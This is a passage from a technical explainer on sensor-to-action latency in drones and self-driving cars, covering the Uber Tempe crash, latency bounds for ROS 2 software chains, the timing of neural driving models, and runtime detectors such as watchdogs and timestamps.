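| 100 ms | 13.2 m/s | 24.0 m/s |
| 300 ms | 11.5 m/s | 16.2 m/s |

A drone that dodges can fly faster than one that stops, but delay lowers its speed limit by a larger fraction. When the delay rises from 100 to 300 ms, the limit falls by a third for a dodging drone and by an eighth for a stopping one. A dodge takes only 0.3 s, so the delay is a large part of the total time, while stopping takes more than a second.

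DroneBelow (2019) reported that drones typically need tens to hundreds of milliseconds to perceive an obstacle, and that the sensor usually causes most of that delay. Falanga and colleagues compared ordinary cameras with event cameras, whose pixels each detect changes in brightness independently instead of waiting for a complete picture. The choice of camera made little difference except at high speed, which fits the small gain from faster sensing in the stopping column. They also tested a drone with an event camera by throwing objects at it.

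A year later the same university, Zurich, announced a system that could respond to fast-moving objects in as little as 3.5 ms. That figure can only cover the time before the drone starts to move, since a drone accelerating at 10 m/s² would shift less than a tenth of a millimetre in that time. According to AIN's *Swiss Researchers Develop Fast 'Detect and Avoid' Tech* (2020), the system detected incoming objects "more than 90 percent of the time" in indoor and outdoor tests. More reliable detection would probably improve safety more than a further cut in delay, because the drone might still miss up to one object in ten.

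Another aircraft leaves less time to react than a stationary obstacle because both aircraft are moving. If two drones approach head-on at 20 m/s each, the gap shrinks by 4 m every tenth of a second. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) presents a collision-avoidance system for small aircraft that relies only on cameras and an onboard computer. In 2026 the Zurich group published a method for training drones with event cameras to fly through clutter. The University of Zurich's page *Event-based Vision, Event Cameras, Event Camera SLAM* describes the computation required as a severe obstacle to using these cameras in robot learning, despite their low latency.

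### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes what the software did in that time.

| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Radar detects the woman; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
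| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the software treats as stationary |
| 4.2–2.7 s | 72 km/h | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | The classification changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | An unknown object is partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | A bicycle is in the car's path and steering around it is no longer possible; the software suppresses braking |
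| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | The suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | The operator turns the steering wheel |

Most of the delay came from interpreting the data. Each time the software reclassified the object, it discarded the record of where the object had been, so it could not determine that the object was crossing the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. As a result, the software did not predict a collision until 4.4 s after it first detected the object.

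Uber had deliberately added another second of delay. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a sudden change in braking, the software delayed its response for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The person in the driver's seat was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but no alert sounded when the delay began. If a crash was unavoidable after that second, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

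The operator had been watching a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 s of entering the straight stretch of road. The simpler UN driver model begins braking after 1.15 s, so a person watching the road would probably have had enough time.

A rough calculation suggests that the slow build-up of braking, as well as the suppression, kept the impact speed high. When the suppression began, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact. Uber limited the build-up of braking to 5 m/s² per second, so reaching 7 m/s² took 1.4 s. Even without the suppression, the car would have hit the woman at roughly 50 to 56 km/h instead of 63 km/h. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s² per second, the same rate that the EU cut-in rule assumes. With that limit and no suppression,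 the impact speed would have been roughly 35 to 38 km/h.

Volvo had built the car with its own automatic emergency braking. Uber switched this off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its system braked 1.4 s before the original moment of impact. The car avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. In the 17 cases, slowing the car gave her time to walk out of its path, so braking could have saved her life even when the car could not stop before reaching her.

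### Acting fast without false alarms

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, because unnecessary hard braking is dangerous too. If a car brakes at 6 m/s² from 60 km/h, a driver behind who responds like the simpler UN driver model needs a gap of about 17 m to avoid hitting it. Excluding the Tempe crash, the NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode from September 2016 to March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The count does not show how many of these rear-end collisions followed unnecessary braking.

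Software can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but waiting delays braking. Suppose a car scans the road ten times a second and wrongly detects an obstacle in one scan in a thousand. If it brakes at every detection, it will brake needlessly 36 times an hour. If it waits for two detections in a row, it will do so once in 28 hours, and if it waits for three, once in about 28,000 hours. Each additional scan delays braking by 0.1 s, in which a car at 60 km/h travels 1.7 m.

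These figures assume that errors in successive scans are independent. In practice, a misleading reflection can persist from one scan to the next, so waiting helps less than calculated. Waiting for several detections in a row can also make the software miss real obstacles. If each scan independently has a 90% chance of detecting a pedestrian, three scans in a row will all detect the pedestrian only 73% of the time.

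A car can reduce this trade-off by braking gently while it checks. At 60 km/h, a 0.4 s check without braking adds 6.7 m to the stopping distance. Slowing at 2 m/s² during the check cuts that by more than 2 m. If the alarm proves false, the car has slowed by only about 3 km/h, and the driver behind has had little to react to. The right amount of early braking depends on how likely the hazard is to be real and how close the following traffic is.

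The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action can be reasonable in a system still under development, where errors are expected. It objected to combining the suppression with not braking when a crash was unavoidable, because that left only the operator to prevent or soften an impact. The EU regulation now rules out not braking in a similar case, by requiring a fully automated vehicle to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h if a pedestrian or cyclist crosses from behind an obstruction.

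After the crash, Uber shortened the suppression in stages while checking for side effects, and then removed it. It also let the car brake hard to reduce the impact of a crash it couldn't avoid, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At the 45 mph (72 km/h) it had allowed in Tempe, a car needs more than three times the braking distance, so the software has to judge hazards from much further away, where false alarms may be harder to rule out.

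## Measuring and bounding the delay from sensor to action

Designers can determine a safe gap or speed for a car only if they know the longest time the car may take to respond. They can measure the delay on a real vehicle or calculate an upper bound that the software should never exceed. Measurements can miss the worst case, while a calculated bound can be more than twice as long as any delay testers observe.

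### Reaction time and data age

Both methods follow a cause-effect chain from the sensor reading to the action. Engineers describe the delay along this chain in two ways. The maximum reaction time is the longest time from an outside event, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, to the first action that takes it into account. The maximum data age is the age of the oldest sensor reading that a current action can still be based on.

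*End-To-End Latency of Cause-Effect Chains* (Günzel, Teper and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both with a chain of three tasks. If we take its time units as milliseconds, the first task reads the sensor at 0, 6 and 12 ms. The 12 ms reading overwrites the 6 ms reading before the next task can use it, so at 17 ms the output changes from one based on the 0 ms reading to one based on the 12 ms reading.

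Suppose a pedestrian steps out just after 0 ms. The reading at 0 ms misses this, so the output first reflects it at 17 ms, a reaction time of almost 17 ms. Just before the output changes, it is still based on the reading from 0 ms, which is almost 17 ms old. The reaction time and the data age therefore measure the same interval.

The same reasoning applies whenever the output switches from one reading to a newer one, so the two maxima are always equal. Engineers had long treated them as different quantities until Günzel, Teper and colleagues (2023) proved this in *On the Equivalence of Maximum Reaction Time and Maximum Data Age*. The proof first traces the data forward from the sensor. It then moves the starting point along the chain one task at a time, tracing the data back to the sensor and forward to the output from each point, and shows that the longest delay never changes.

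The proof needs few assumptions. Each task must read before it writes, its runs must stay in order, and data must have passed through the whole chain once since the system started. The proof measures a reading's age until a newer result replaces the one based on that reading. Some earlier definitions measure age only until the software last writes a result based on the reading, which in the example gives 11 ms instead of 17 ms. With the fuller definition, one calculation gives both maxima. Choosing the best starting point made the calculation up to 1,600 times faster on artificial sets of tasks modelled on car software.

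### An upper bound for the whole chain

Suppose each task in a chain starts at regular intervals, its period *T*. Its worst-case response time *R* is the longest time from the moment it is due to start until it finishes, including any wait for the processor. New data may arrive just after a task has read its input. The data then waits up to *T* for the next run, which takes up to *R* to finish. Each task therefore adds at most *T* + *R*, and the delay along a chain of *n* tasks is at most:

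delay ≤ (*T*₁ + *R*₁) + (*T*₂ + *R*₂) + … + (*T*ₙ + *R*ₙ)

Davare and colleagues published this bound in 2007. The table applies it to a simple driving system.

| Task | Period | Worst-case response time | Longest delay added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 100 ms | 80 ms | 180 ms |
| Planning | 100 ms | 50 ms | 150 ms |
| Control | 30 ms | 10 ms | 40 ms |
| **Total** | **230 ms** | **140 ms** | **370 ms** |

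The software's delay is bounded at 370 ms, in which a car at 60 km/h travels 6.2 m. Response times account for at most 140 ms of this, or 2.3 m of travel, and data waits for the next task to start during the other 230 ms. Designers still have to add the delays of the sensor, the brakes and the steering, which the bound doesn't include.

The formula also shows which change would help most. Making perception twice as fast would save 40 ms. Starting planning exactly 80 ms after each perception run begins would save 100 ms, because a fresh result would always be ready. This would lower the bound to 270 ms without a faster computer, but the two tasks would need a common clock. Starting planning whenever a perception result arrives would save the same 100 ms.

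Günzel and colleagues describe a tighter bound for tasks that share a processor when the later task has lower priority. The later task cannot start while the earlier one is running, so it cannot read old data just before a new result appears. The researchers also show that engineers can split a chain into parts, bound the delay in each part and add the results. A supplier can therefore bound the delay in its own component without knowing how the rest of the car works.

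A real car has many chains that branch and merge. Sobhani and Kim (2025), in *Modeling and Scheduling of Fusion Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found three ways tasks in Autoware combine several inputs. Some run on a timer, some wait until every input has arrived, and some run as soon as any input changes. A task that waits for every input can delay a fresh lidar scan when a camera is slow. A task that runs on any change responds sooner but may combine new data with old. The system's maximum reaction time is the longest reaction time over all paths from a sensor to an action.

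### How long one task can run

A task's response time depends on its worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long it can run on given hardware. Engineers can calculate this bound by examining every path through the program with a model of the processor. They can also run the program many times and add a margin to the longest time they observe, but Yano and Azumi warn that this can underestimate the true worst case.

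Calculating the delay works well on a simple processor, where each instruction takes a known time. Faster processors keep recently used data in caches, small memories that respond more quickly than main memory, and several processor cores often share one cache. *Reducing End-to-End Latency of Cause-Effect Chains with Shared Cache Analysis* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models a processor that takes 6 clock cycles to fetch data from the shared cache and 30 if the data is not there. A program that makes 1,000 such requests spends 6,000 cycles on them at best and 30,000 at worst. Software on another core can push the program's data out of the cache at any time, so an analysis that ignores the other cores often has to assume that every request takes 30 cycles.

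Zhu and colleagues used the task schedule to work out when each core could access the cache. Their method counts a conflict only if two cores could need the same part of the cache at the same time. In the best configurations, this reduced the average calculated maximum latency by 34% with two cores and 26% with four. Designers could therefore rely on a shorter bound, although the software ran no faster.

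The gain shrank as the system grew. For chains of four tasks on four cores, the average reduction was only 6–10%, and the analysis took about 19 minutes. The method also requires a schedule fixed in advance and effectively one chain per core. The team tested it on small benchmark programs, and driving software is much larger and less regular.

Driving software also runs its neural networks on graphics chips (GPUs). Several networks may have to wait for the same GPU, and the GPU may compete with the main processor for memory. Yano and Azumi note that most timing theory covers only the main processor.

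Even on perfectly predictable hardware, the run time would depend on the scene. A program that compares every pair of nearby objects makes 45 comparisons for 10 objects and 1,225 for 50. Designers can keep the worst-case run time short by limiting how many objects the program compares, but the program must then select which ones to ignore.

### Bounds with a probability attached

A bound that covers every conceivable run may be too long to be useful. Engineers can instead calculate a probabilistic worst-case execution time, which gives an upper bound on the probability that a run takes longer than a given time. They can then choose a time limit so that the probability of exceeding it stays within the failure rate their safety goal allows.

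A task that runs ten times a second runs 36,000 times an hour. If it may be late only once in 100 million hours, the probability that any given run is late must be below about 3 in 10 trillion. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about 300 million hours without a late run. They therefore measure far fewer runs, fit a statistical curve to the slowest ones and extrapolate.

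The extrapolation is reliable only if the tests resemble later operation, including the scenes and the other software running on the computer. The slowest runs must follow the same curve as the moderately slow ones. This assumption fails if a rare situation triggers a much longer calculation that never occurred in testing. Many methods also assume that run times are independent, but a crowded junction can slow the software for many cycles in a row.

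The total delay also depends on whether the stages slow down together. For He and Shi's car, the highest totals, 1,037 ms for the 99th percentile and 1,418 ms for the maximum, exactly equal the sums of the values for the four separate stages. Those sums are correct for the whole chain only if all the stages are slow at the same time. If the stages varied independently, the total would have a standard deviation of about 64 ms instead of the 123 ms that He and Shi list, and very long delays would be much rarer. A crowded scene probably slows several stages at once, so the true figures likely lie between these extremes.

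Yano and Azumi suggest modeling run time as a function of the scene, using features such as the number of objects and lidar points, and using probabilities only for the variation that remains. No complete model of this kind exists yet for driving software.

### What measurements of driving software show

On He and Shi's car, moving data between programs took longer than processing it. Communication took 369 ms of the average 522 ms from sensor data to decision, and 112 ms of the 119 ms in planning. ROS 2, the framework that connects the programs, converted data into a standard message format, copied it and converted it back at the other end.

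He and Shi's replacement lets programs on the same computer share data directly in memory. Localization ran 9.5 times a second with it, up from 7.5. They estimated that using it throughout would cut the average delay to 290 ms and shorten the stopping distance at 64 km/h by 4.1 m, but on the car itself they replaced only the communication for localization.

Teper, Betz and colleagues compared measured delays with a calculated bound in *End-To-End Timing Analysis and Optimization of Multi-Executor ROS 2 Systems* (2024). They ran software written for the Indy Autonomous Challenge, a competition for driverless racing cars, in simulation on a server. For each configuration, they took about 70,000 measurements of the delay along a chain of eleven tasks from the lidar to the controller.

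The bound has to account for how ROS 2 schedules tasks. A component called an executor collects the tasks that are ready and runs them all to completion before checking for new ones. A message that arrives just after a check may wait for the whole batch, and this can happen at every step of the chain.

An optimization program then searched for settings that would lower the bound. It could change how often timers ran, whether timers or messages had priority, how programs sent messages and which programs shared an executor.

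| Configuration | Measured mean | Measured maximum | Calculated bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 157 ms | 312 ms | 836 ms |
| Lowest bound | 187 ms | 379 ms | 416 ms |
| Lowest measured maximum | 150 ms | 250 ms | 420 ms |
| Lowest mean | 146 ms | 309 ms | 494 ms |

The optimization cut the bound by up to 50.2%, the measured maximum by up to 19.8% and the mean by up to 7.2%, each in a different configuration. The configuration with the lowest bound had a mean 19% higher than the original's. The one with the lowest measured maximum is probably the best compromise, because its bound is only 1% above the lowest.

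At 200 km/h, a car travels 17 m during the longest delay measured with the original settings and 46 m during the calculated bound. The tests may have missed rare delays, and the bound may include a combination of delays that never occurs, so the true worst case probably lies in between. No measured delay exceeded its bound, but the team calculated the bounds from the longest execution times it had measured, so a slower run could still exceed them.

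### Large neural driving models

Some recent driving systems use one large neural network to turn camera images into a planned path. Vision-language-action models can also reason about the scene in words before they choose a path, and world models predict how the scene will develop. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for 11 driving networks on the same type of GPU. The smaller, conventional networks took 63–85 ms per plan, while the vision-language-action and world models took between 0.49 and 4.1 seconds.

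The team then installed five of the large models in a full-size electric van with the same type of GPU. The table gives the median time each network took to produce a plan.

| Model | Laboratory | Van, model alone | Van, all software running | Van, display tools closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVA | 947 ms | 947 ms | 1,133 ms | 976 ms |
| ReCogDrive | 513 ms | 627 ms | 1,334 ms | 741 ms |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 485 ms | 509 ms | 980 ms | 598 ms |
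| WAM-Flow | 781 ms | 900 ms | 2,657 ms | 1,207 ms |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 959 ms | 1,337 ms | 4,531 ms | 2,014 ms |

Three of the five ran at least 15% slower in the van than in the laboratory, even with nothing else running. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the further slowdown to three programs that only displayed information on a screen. When they closed those programs, they also closed one that distributed camera images, so the display programs may not explain the whole difference.

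The network's run time was also only part of the delay. DriveVA needed 1.03 s to compute a plan, but 1.50 s passed between the camera image and the finished plan. Preparing the images and publishing the result took most of the difference. The van then followed each plan until the next one arrived, 1.5 s later. The median age of the image behind the current plan was therefore 2.26 s, more than twice the network's run time. A smaller model, LTF, took 69 ms in the laboratory but 0.81 s from image to plan in the van.

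Huang and colleagues required 95% of plans to be ready within 1.2 s of the image, which sets no upper bound on the delay for the other 5%. Three models met this requirement and together completed 14 of 15 trips on a 143 m route. DriveVA and ReCogDrive missed it and completed none of their ten trips. Missing the limit does not fully explain the difference, because ReCogDrive missed it by only 4 ms.

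Published delays for the same family of models can differ widely. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports 99 ms for an NVIDIA driving model, just within what it calls the typical real-time requirement of 100 ms. *FlashDrive* (2026) reports 704 ms for Alpamayo 1, its name for the R1 model. The tests may have used different computers, software and versions of the model. Even at 99 ms, a model that starts every 100 ms can add as much as 199 ms to the delay from sensor to action, because new data may wait up to 100 ms for the next run.

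*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes four stages in the model's operation: preparing the input, reasoning about the scene, generating a series of steering and acceleration commands, and converting these into a path. Huang and colleagues found that the length of Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning depends on the image, so reasoning time can vary from scene to scene.

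*FlashDrive* cut Alpamayo 1's total delay from 704 to 155 ms. The time spent generating reasoning text fell from 263 to 50 ms. Average error fell by 0.21 m when the model generated one path, but when it generated six, the error of the best one rose by 0.11 m.

Readers also need to check what a published delay figure includes. *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026) starts timing once the images are in the GPU's memory and leaves out preprocessing, data transfer and control. Such figures are useful for comparing networks but do not show how soon a car will react.

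### Designs that keep the delay bounded

Designers can make delays easier to bound by controlling when tasks run. With fixed-priority scheduling, each task has a permanent rank, and the processor always runs the highest-ranked task that is ready. If the scheduler can interrupt a running task, engineers can calculate the worst-case response time of a task with execution time *C* from:

*R* = *C* + the sum of ⌈*R*/*T*ⱼ⌉*C*ⱼ over all higher-priority tasks *j*

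The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. In the earlier example, suppose perception has its own processor, while control and planning share another. Control needs 10 ms of processor time every 30 ms and has priority. Planning needs 30 ms every 100 ms. Control can run once in the first 30 ms, which delays the end of planning to 40 ms. Control can run twice in 40 ms, which delays it to 50 ms. Control can still run only twice in 50 ms, so planning's worst-case response time is 50 ms, the figure in the table.

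If planning had priority instead, control might have to wait 30 ms and finish after 40 ms, when its next run should already have started. The processor would still be using 63% of its capacity, but control would miss deadlines. In this example, giving priority to the task with the shorter period prevents those misses.

In another approach, logical execution time, each task reads its input at the start of its period and delivers its output at its deadline, even if the result is ready earlier. This removes jitter, and the timing stays the same if engineers install a faster processor or add other software, as long as every task still meets its deadline.

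The disadvantage is that early results have to wait. In the earlier example, the bound remains 370 ms if each task's deadline equals its worst-case response time, but rises to 460 ms if the deadline is the end of the task's period.

Fixed times also let engineers calculate the reaction time for an event at any moment, not just the maximum. *Shape-Aware Analysis of End-to-End Latency Under LET* (Günzel, Becker and Casini) gives an example with three tasks that have periods of 6, 10 and 5 ms. The reaction time varies between 21 and 35 ms, depending on when the event happens, and averages 28 ms. Adding up the periods and deadlines gives a bound of 42 ms, which is 20% longer than the exact maximum.

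Engineers can also work out the whole schedule before the vehicle runs. Sobhani and Kim's method searches for the order of tasks that minimizes the maximum reaction time or optimizes another measure, such as the time difference between combined sensor readings. The computer then repeats that order. This schedule is predictable, but it relies on known execution times, and engineers must recalculate it when they change the software.

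The network between computers can also delay data. An uncompressed image of 1,920 by 1,200 pixels, at one byte per pixel, takes about 18 ms to send over a one-gigabit-per-second network link. A brake command queued behind that image arrives about 18 ms late. Giving the command priority reduces the wait to about 0.01 ms, the time needed to finish sending the current packet.

Priority alone does not determine which message goes first when several urgent ones arrive together. A time-scheduled network reserves regular time slots for urgent messages. Every switch keeps other traffic off the link during those slots, so an urgent message always takes about the same time to arrive. All the switches and computers need synchronized clocks, because a device with a wrong clock may miss its slot.

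### Keeping critical software separate

The display tools in the van show that unimportant software can slow down important software. Yano and Azumi divide driving software into three levels. The emergency stop is the most critical, followed by normal perception, planning and control, with data logging and displays at the bottom. Work at a lower level should never delay work at a higher one.

Using a separate computer for each level provides the strongest protection, but it adds weight and cost, uses more power and leaves much of the computers' capacity idle. On a shared computer, Linux can reserve some processor cores for critical tasks and run everything else on the others. The cores may still compete for caches, memory and the GPU. Yano and Azumi consider it an open problem to prove that such isolation works on ordinary Linux and ROS 2.

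Drones have an even stronger reason to separate their software, because their fastest control loop leaves little time. If a camera program delayed an 800-hertz loop by 50 ms, the drone would miss 40 corrections. If it were rolling at 200 degrees per second, it would roll 10 degrees in that time.

Many drones therefore run stabilization on a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip. It runs a few tasks under a simple real-time operating system and reads the gyroscope directly. A separate, more powerful computer processes camera images, plans the route and sends the microcontroller a target such as a desired velocity. If that computer slows down or crashes, the microcontroller can still keep the drone level. Its tasks are also short and simple enough for engineers to bound their execution times, which they cannot easily do for a large neural network.

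The small test car in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) uses the same principle within one chip. Its control task runs 100 times a second and needs only 1% of the processor's time, while less urgent work keeps one of the two cores busy 93% of the time. Separating the tasks does not make the camera data any newer. The median delay from image to motor signal was 59.5 ms, of which the neural network took 2.5 ms.

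Full-size cars can separate fast control from slow perception too. *Beyond Planning* (2026) tests a simulated car in which perception takes about 16 ms per cycle and the fast control step takes less than 0.5 ms. Control can therefore keep correcting the car's course between perception results. The driving score barely changed when perception ran less often.

### The gap between theory and deployed software

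These methods work only if the software behaves as the analysis assumes. Yano and Azumi, who both have ties to TIER IV, a company that works on Autoware, compared timing theory with real driving software. They found three gaps besides the problems with GPUs and varying scenes.

Classical scheduling theory sets a deadline for each task, but safety depends on the delay along the whole chain from sensor to action. ROS 2 schedules callbacks, small pieces of code that run when a timer expires or a message arrives, rather than whole tasks or chains. Engineers therefore have to translate a limit for the chain into limits for many callbacks.

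Safety also depends on several measures, including latency, data age and the time difference between combined readings. Improving one can worsen another. For example, making a task wait for matching camera and lidar data reduces the time difference but delays the reaction. Existing methods analyse only a few of these measures together.

Because no one can rule out rare deadline misses, the car needs early warning of them and a reliable emergency stop. Researchers have studied the warning, the switch to emergency mode and the timing of the stop separately, but no single analysis yet covers all three.

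Part of the difficulty is that analysts usually assume a task sends its result when it finishes, but a ROS 2 program can send a message at any point during its run. ROS 2's communication system also runs its own threads, which take processor time that analysts may leave out. Yano and Azumi recommend giving each callback its own operating-system thread, so the operating system can schedule it directly, and using programming tools that send a result only when a task is complete. They conclude that no combination of existing tools can fully guarantee the safety of a whole driving system.

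The shared processor example shows why an analysis has to include the emergency stop. Control and planning already use 63% of the processor's capacity. If the stop needs 15 ms of processor time in every 30 ms, the total rises to 113%, and some tasks will be late. Without planning, the total is 83% and both remaining tasks can meet their deadlines. The car can therefore stop safely only if it suspends planning as soon as the emergency begins.

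## Detecting late, stale or missing data during operation

A car can begin its emergency stop only once something detects that the normal software is late or has stopped. Engineers combine several detectors because each misses faults that another can catch. The table starts with the simplest, which only checks that a processor is running, and ends with those that check the data.

| Detector | Input | Raises an alarm when | Faults that escape |
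|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware watchdog | A regular signal from the software | The signal does not arrive in time | Software that sends the signal but computes nothing useful |
| Heartbeat | A regular "still running" message | Several messages in a row are missing | Frozen data |
| Deadline and order checks | The times at which a program passes marked points | A step takes too long or comes out of order | Delays between programs |
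| Counters and checksums | Extra fields in each message | A message is missing, repeated or damaged | A constant delay; wrong data sent correctly |
| Timestamps | The time of the original sensor reading | The reading is too old | A wrong clock; old data with a new timestamp |
| Plausibility checks | Readings from different sensors | The readings disagree too much | A fault that affects all the sensors alike |

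### Watchdogs and heartbeats

A hardware watchdog is a countdown timer that runs independently of the software, so it works even if every program on the processor has crashed. The software must restart the countdown regularly, for example every 10 ms. If the countdown reaches zero, the watchdog restarts the processor or switches off its outputs. The watchdog needs its own clock, because a shared clock could fail and stop both the processor and the watchdog.

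Programmers have to choose carefully which part of the software restarts the watchdog's countdown, because a simple timer routine can keep restarting it while the main program is stuck. Some watchdogs also trigger when the signal comes too early, which catches a program that is skipping part of its work, but none of them check whether the results are right.

Restarting a processor takes time, and a multicopter starts to fall as soon as its motors stop. Many vehicles therefore have a second computer that can take over. It monitors the first through heartbeats, which are short messages the first sends at fixed intervals.

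The second computer usually waits until several heartbeats are missing, to avoid false alarms. If heartbeats are due every 20 ms and the network loses one in 10,000, reacting to every loss would cause 18 false alarms an hour. Waiting for three losses in a row would reduce this to one false alarm in more than five million hours if the losses were independent. In practice, a burst of network traffic can delay several heartbeats at once, so false alarms would be more frequent.

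A heartbeat can continue while the data are frozen, because the software that sends it may keep running after another part has failed. Suppose the program that tracks other vehicles hangs while a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). A separate routine on the same computer still sends a heartbeat every 20 ms, and the planner, which runs on a 100 ms timer, keeps using the last list of vehicles. Over the next second, the second computer receives 50 heartbeats and ten new plans, all on time, but the car travels 20 m using the same list.

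Programmers can reduce this risk by sending the heartbeat only after the tracker has processed a new scan. The heartbeat then stops when the tracker hangs, but it continues if the lidar is stuck and keeps sending the same scan.

### The fault-tolerant time interval

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, sets the time limit for all these detectors. Its fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism responds. Detection and response together must fit inside this interval.

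In the example with a heartbeat every 20 ms, the second computer detects a failure up to 60 ms after the last heartbeat, when three are missing. If it needs another 50 ms to take control, the total is 110 ms, and a car at 130 km/h travels about 4 m in that time. If the second computer checks for heartbeats only every 10 ms, the total can reach 120 ms.

Whether 110 ms is short enough depends on the fault. A 1.9 m wide car centred in a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m of room on each side. If a steering fault accelerates it sideways at 3 m/s², it crosses the line after 0.73 s. If a backup takes over after 110 ms and steers back equally hard, the car stays within 4 cm of its original course.

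A backup that takes over after 0.7 s is too late because the car, though still in its lane, is already moving sideways at 2.1 m/s. The backup has to take over within about 0.52 s to keep the car in its lane. Designers therefore have to allow for the time the vehicle needs to recover as well as the time to switch computers.

The same 110 ms would be far too long for a drone's innermost control loop, because a drone rolling at 200 degrees per second would roll another 22 degrees in that time.

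### Checks on programs and messages

Deadline and order checks track timing and sequence within a program. Programmers mark points in the code, and a monitor records when the program passes each one. The monitor raises an alarm if the program takes too long between two points or passes them in an order the design does not allow, such as sending a brake command before checking it against the speed limit for the manoeuvre. These checks do not cover the time data spend between programs, so they can miss a 200 ms delay in a planner's input queue if the planner itself always finishes within its allotted 50 ms.

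AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that standardizes car software, considers six types of fault in messages between programs: repetition, loss, insertion, wrong order, corruption and delay. Its *E2E Protocol Specification* (2024) defines extra fields that help the receiver detect them. A counter that rises by one with each message exposes repeated, lost and reordered messages. An identifier exposes a message that does not belong in the stream, and a checksum calculated from the content exposes corruption. The receiver also needs a timeout, because a message that never arrives has no fields to check.

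The checksum and the counter can each miss errors. An 8-bit checksum has only 256 possible values, so about one randomly scrambled message in 256 still passes. A 4-bit counter repeats every 16 messages, so if exactly 16 are lost, the next one carries the expected number. With messages every 20 ms, that gap lasts more than 300 ms, so the timeout should catch it.

A constant delay is harder to detect. If every message arrives 200 ms late, the counters still rise by one, the checksums are still correct and a new message still arrives every 20 ms. The frozen tracker would also pass these checks, because the planner keeps sending new messages with valid counters and checksums.

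### Timestamps and clocks

A receiver can detect late or stale data if each result includes the time of the sensor reading it is based on. The receiver subtracts that time from the current time and rejects data that are too old.

Toba and Azumi (2024), in *Deadline Miss Early Detection Method for DAG Tasks Considering Variable Execution Time*, describe a rule for rejecting stale data in driving software. A task that combines several inputs accepts each one only if its age is within a chosen multiple of its source's period. In their example, the source runs every 30 ms and the limit is 60 ms. A task that starts at 100 ms rejects results based on readings taken at 0 and 30 ms, and accepts one based on a reading taken at 60 ms.

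In this scheme, the combining task timestamps its output with the time the task started. The limit therefore applies to each stage separately. With three such stages in a row and a 60 ms limit at each, the last stage can start with a sensor reading that is 180 ms old without failing any check. If each stage also passed on the oldest original timestamp, designers could limit the total age.

Checking the age of sensor data by its timestamp works only if the sensor's clock agrees with the computer's. If a lidar's clock is 50 ms ahead of the computer's, a scan that is 150 ms old appears to be 100 ms old. A clock that drifts by 50 parts per million, a plausible error for ordinary quartz, is off by 3 ms after a minute and 180 ms after an hour.

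Modern cars correct clock drift with the Precision Time Protocol, in which computers exchange timestamped messages to measure the difference between their clocks. The calculation assumes that messages take equally long in both directions. If one direction takes 2 ms longer, the clocks end up 1 ms apart. A reading with a future timestamp is a clear sign that synchronization has failed.

Timestamps can also be wrong from the start, as they were on the Mars helicopter Ingenuity after it lost one picture. If the camera had numbered its pictures, a check for missing numbers could have exposed the loss. Neither numbers nor timestamps would reveal that a camera had sent its last picture again and labeled it as new.

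### Comparing sensors with each other

A plausibility check can catch a frozen camera image by comparing the camera with another sensor. If successive images show no movement while the wheel sensors measure 20 m/s, at least one of the sensors is wrong. The check cannot detect a frozen image while the car is stationary, because a working camera would also show an unchanging scene. The fault may therefore stay hidden until the car sets off.

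These checks are better at detecting frozen data than late data. A lidar speed estimate that is 100 ms late still matches the wheel speed while the car travels at constant speed. Even when the car brakes at 5 m/s², the two differ by only 0.5 m/s, which may be within the tolerance for ordinary measurement errors. Comparing positions works better, because a car at 20 m/s travels 2 m in 100 ms.

When two sensors disagree, the software may not be able to tell which is wrong. With three, it can go with the majority, unless the same cause affects two of them. Fog can degrade a camera and a lidar together, and sensors that share a clock can all have the same wrong time.

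### Monitoring a whole chain

Since each simple check covers only part of the path from sensor to action, researchers have built monitors for whole cause-effect chains. *Online latency monitoring of time-sensitive event chains in safety-critical applications* (Peeck, Schlatow and Ernst, 2021) describes an early one, designed for Autoware.Auto, a previous version of Autoware. The chain ran about once every 120 ms, from two lidars through four programs on two computers to a planned path.

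Combining existing checks would overestimate the total delay. AUTOSAR measures the time between marked points within one program, and a function in ROS 2's communication layer measures the time between messages. On the second computer, the delay from the first program to the last was much smaller than the sum of the separate delays, so a monitor that added them up would raise false alarms.

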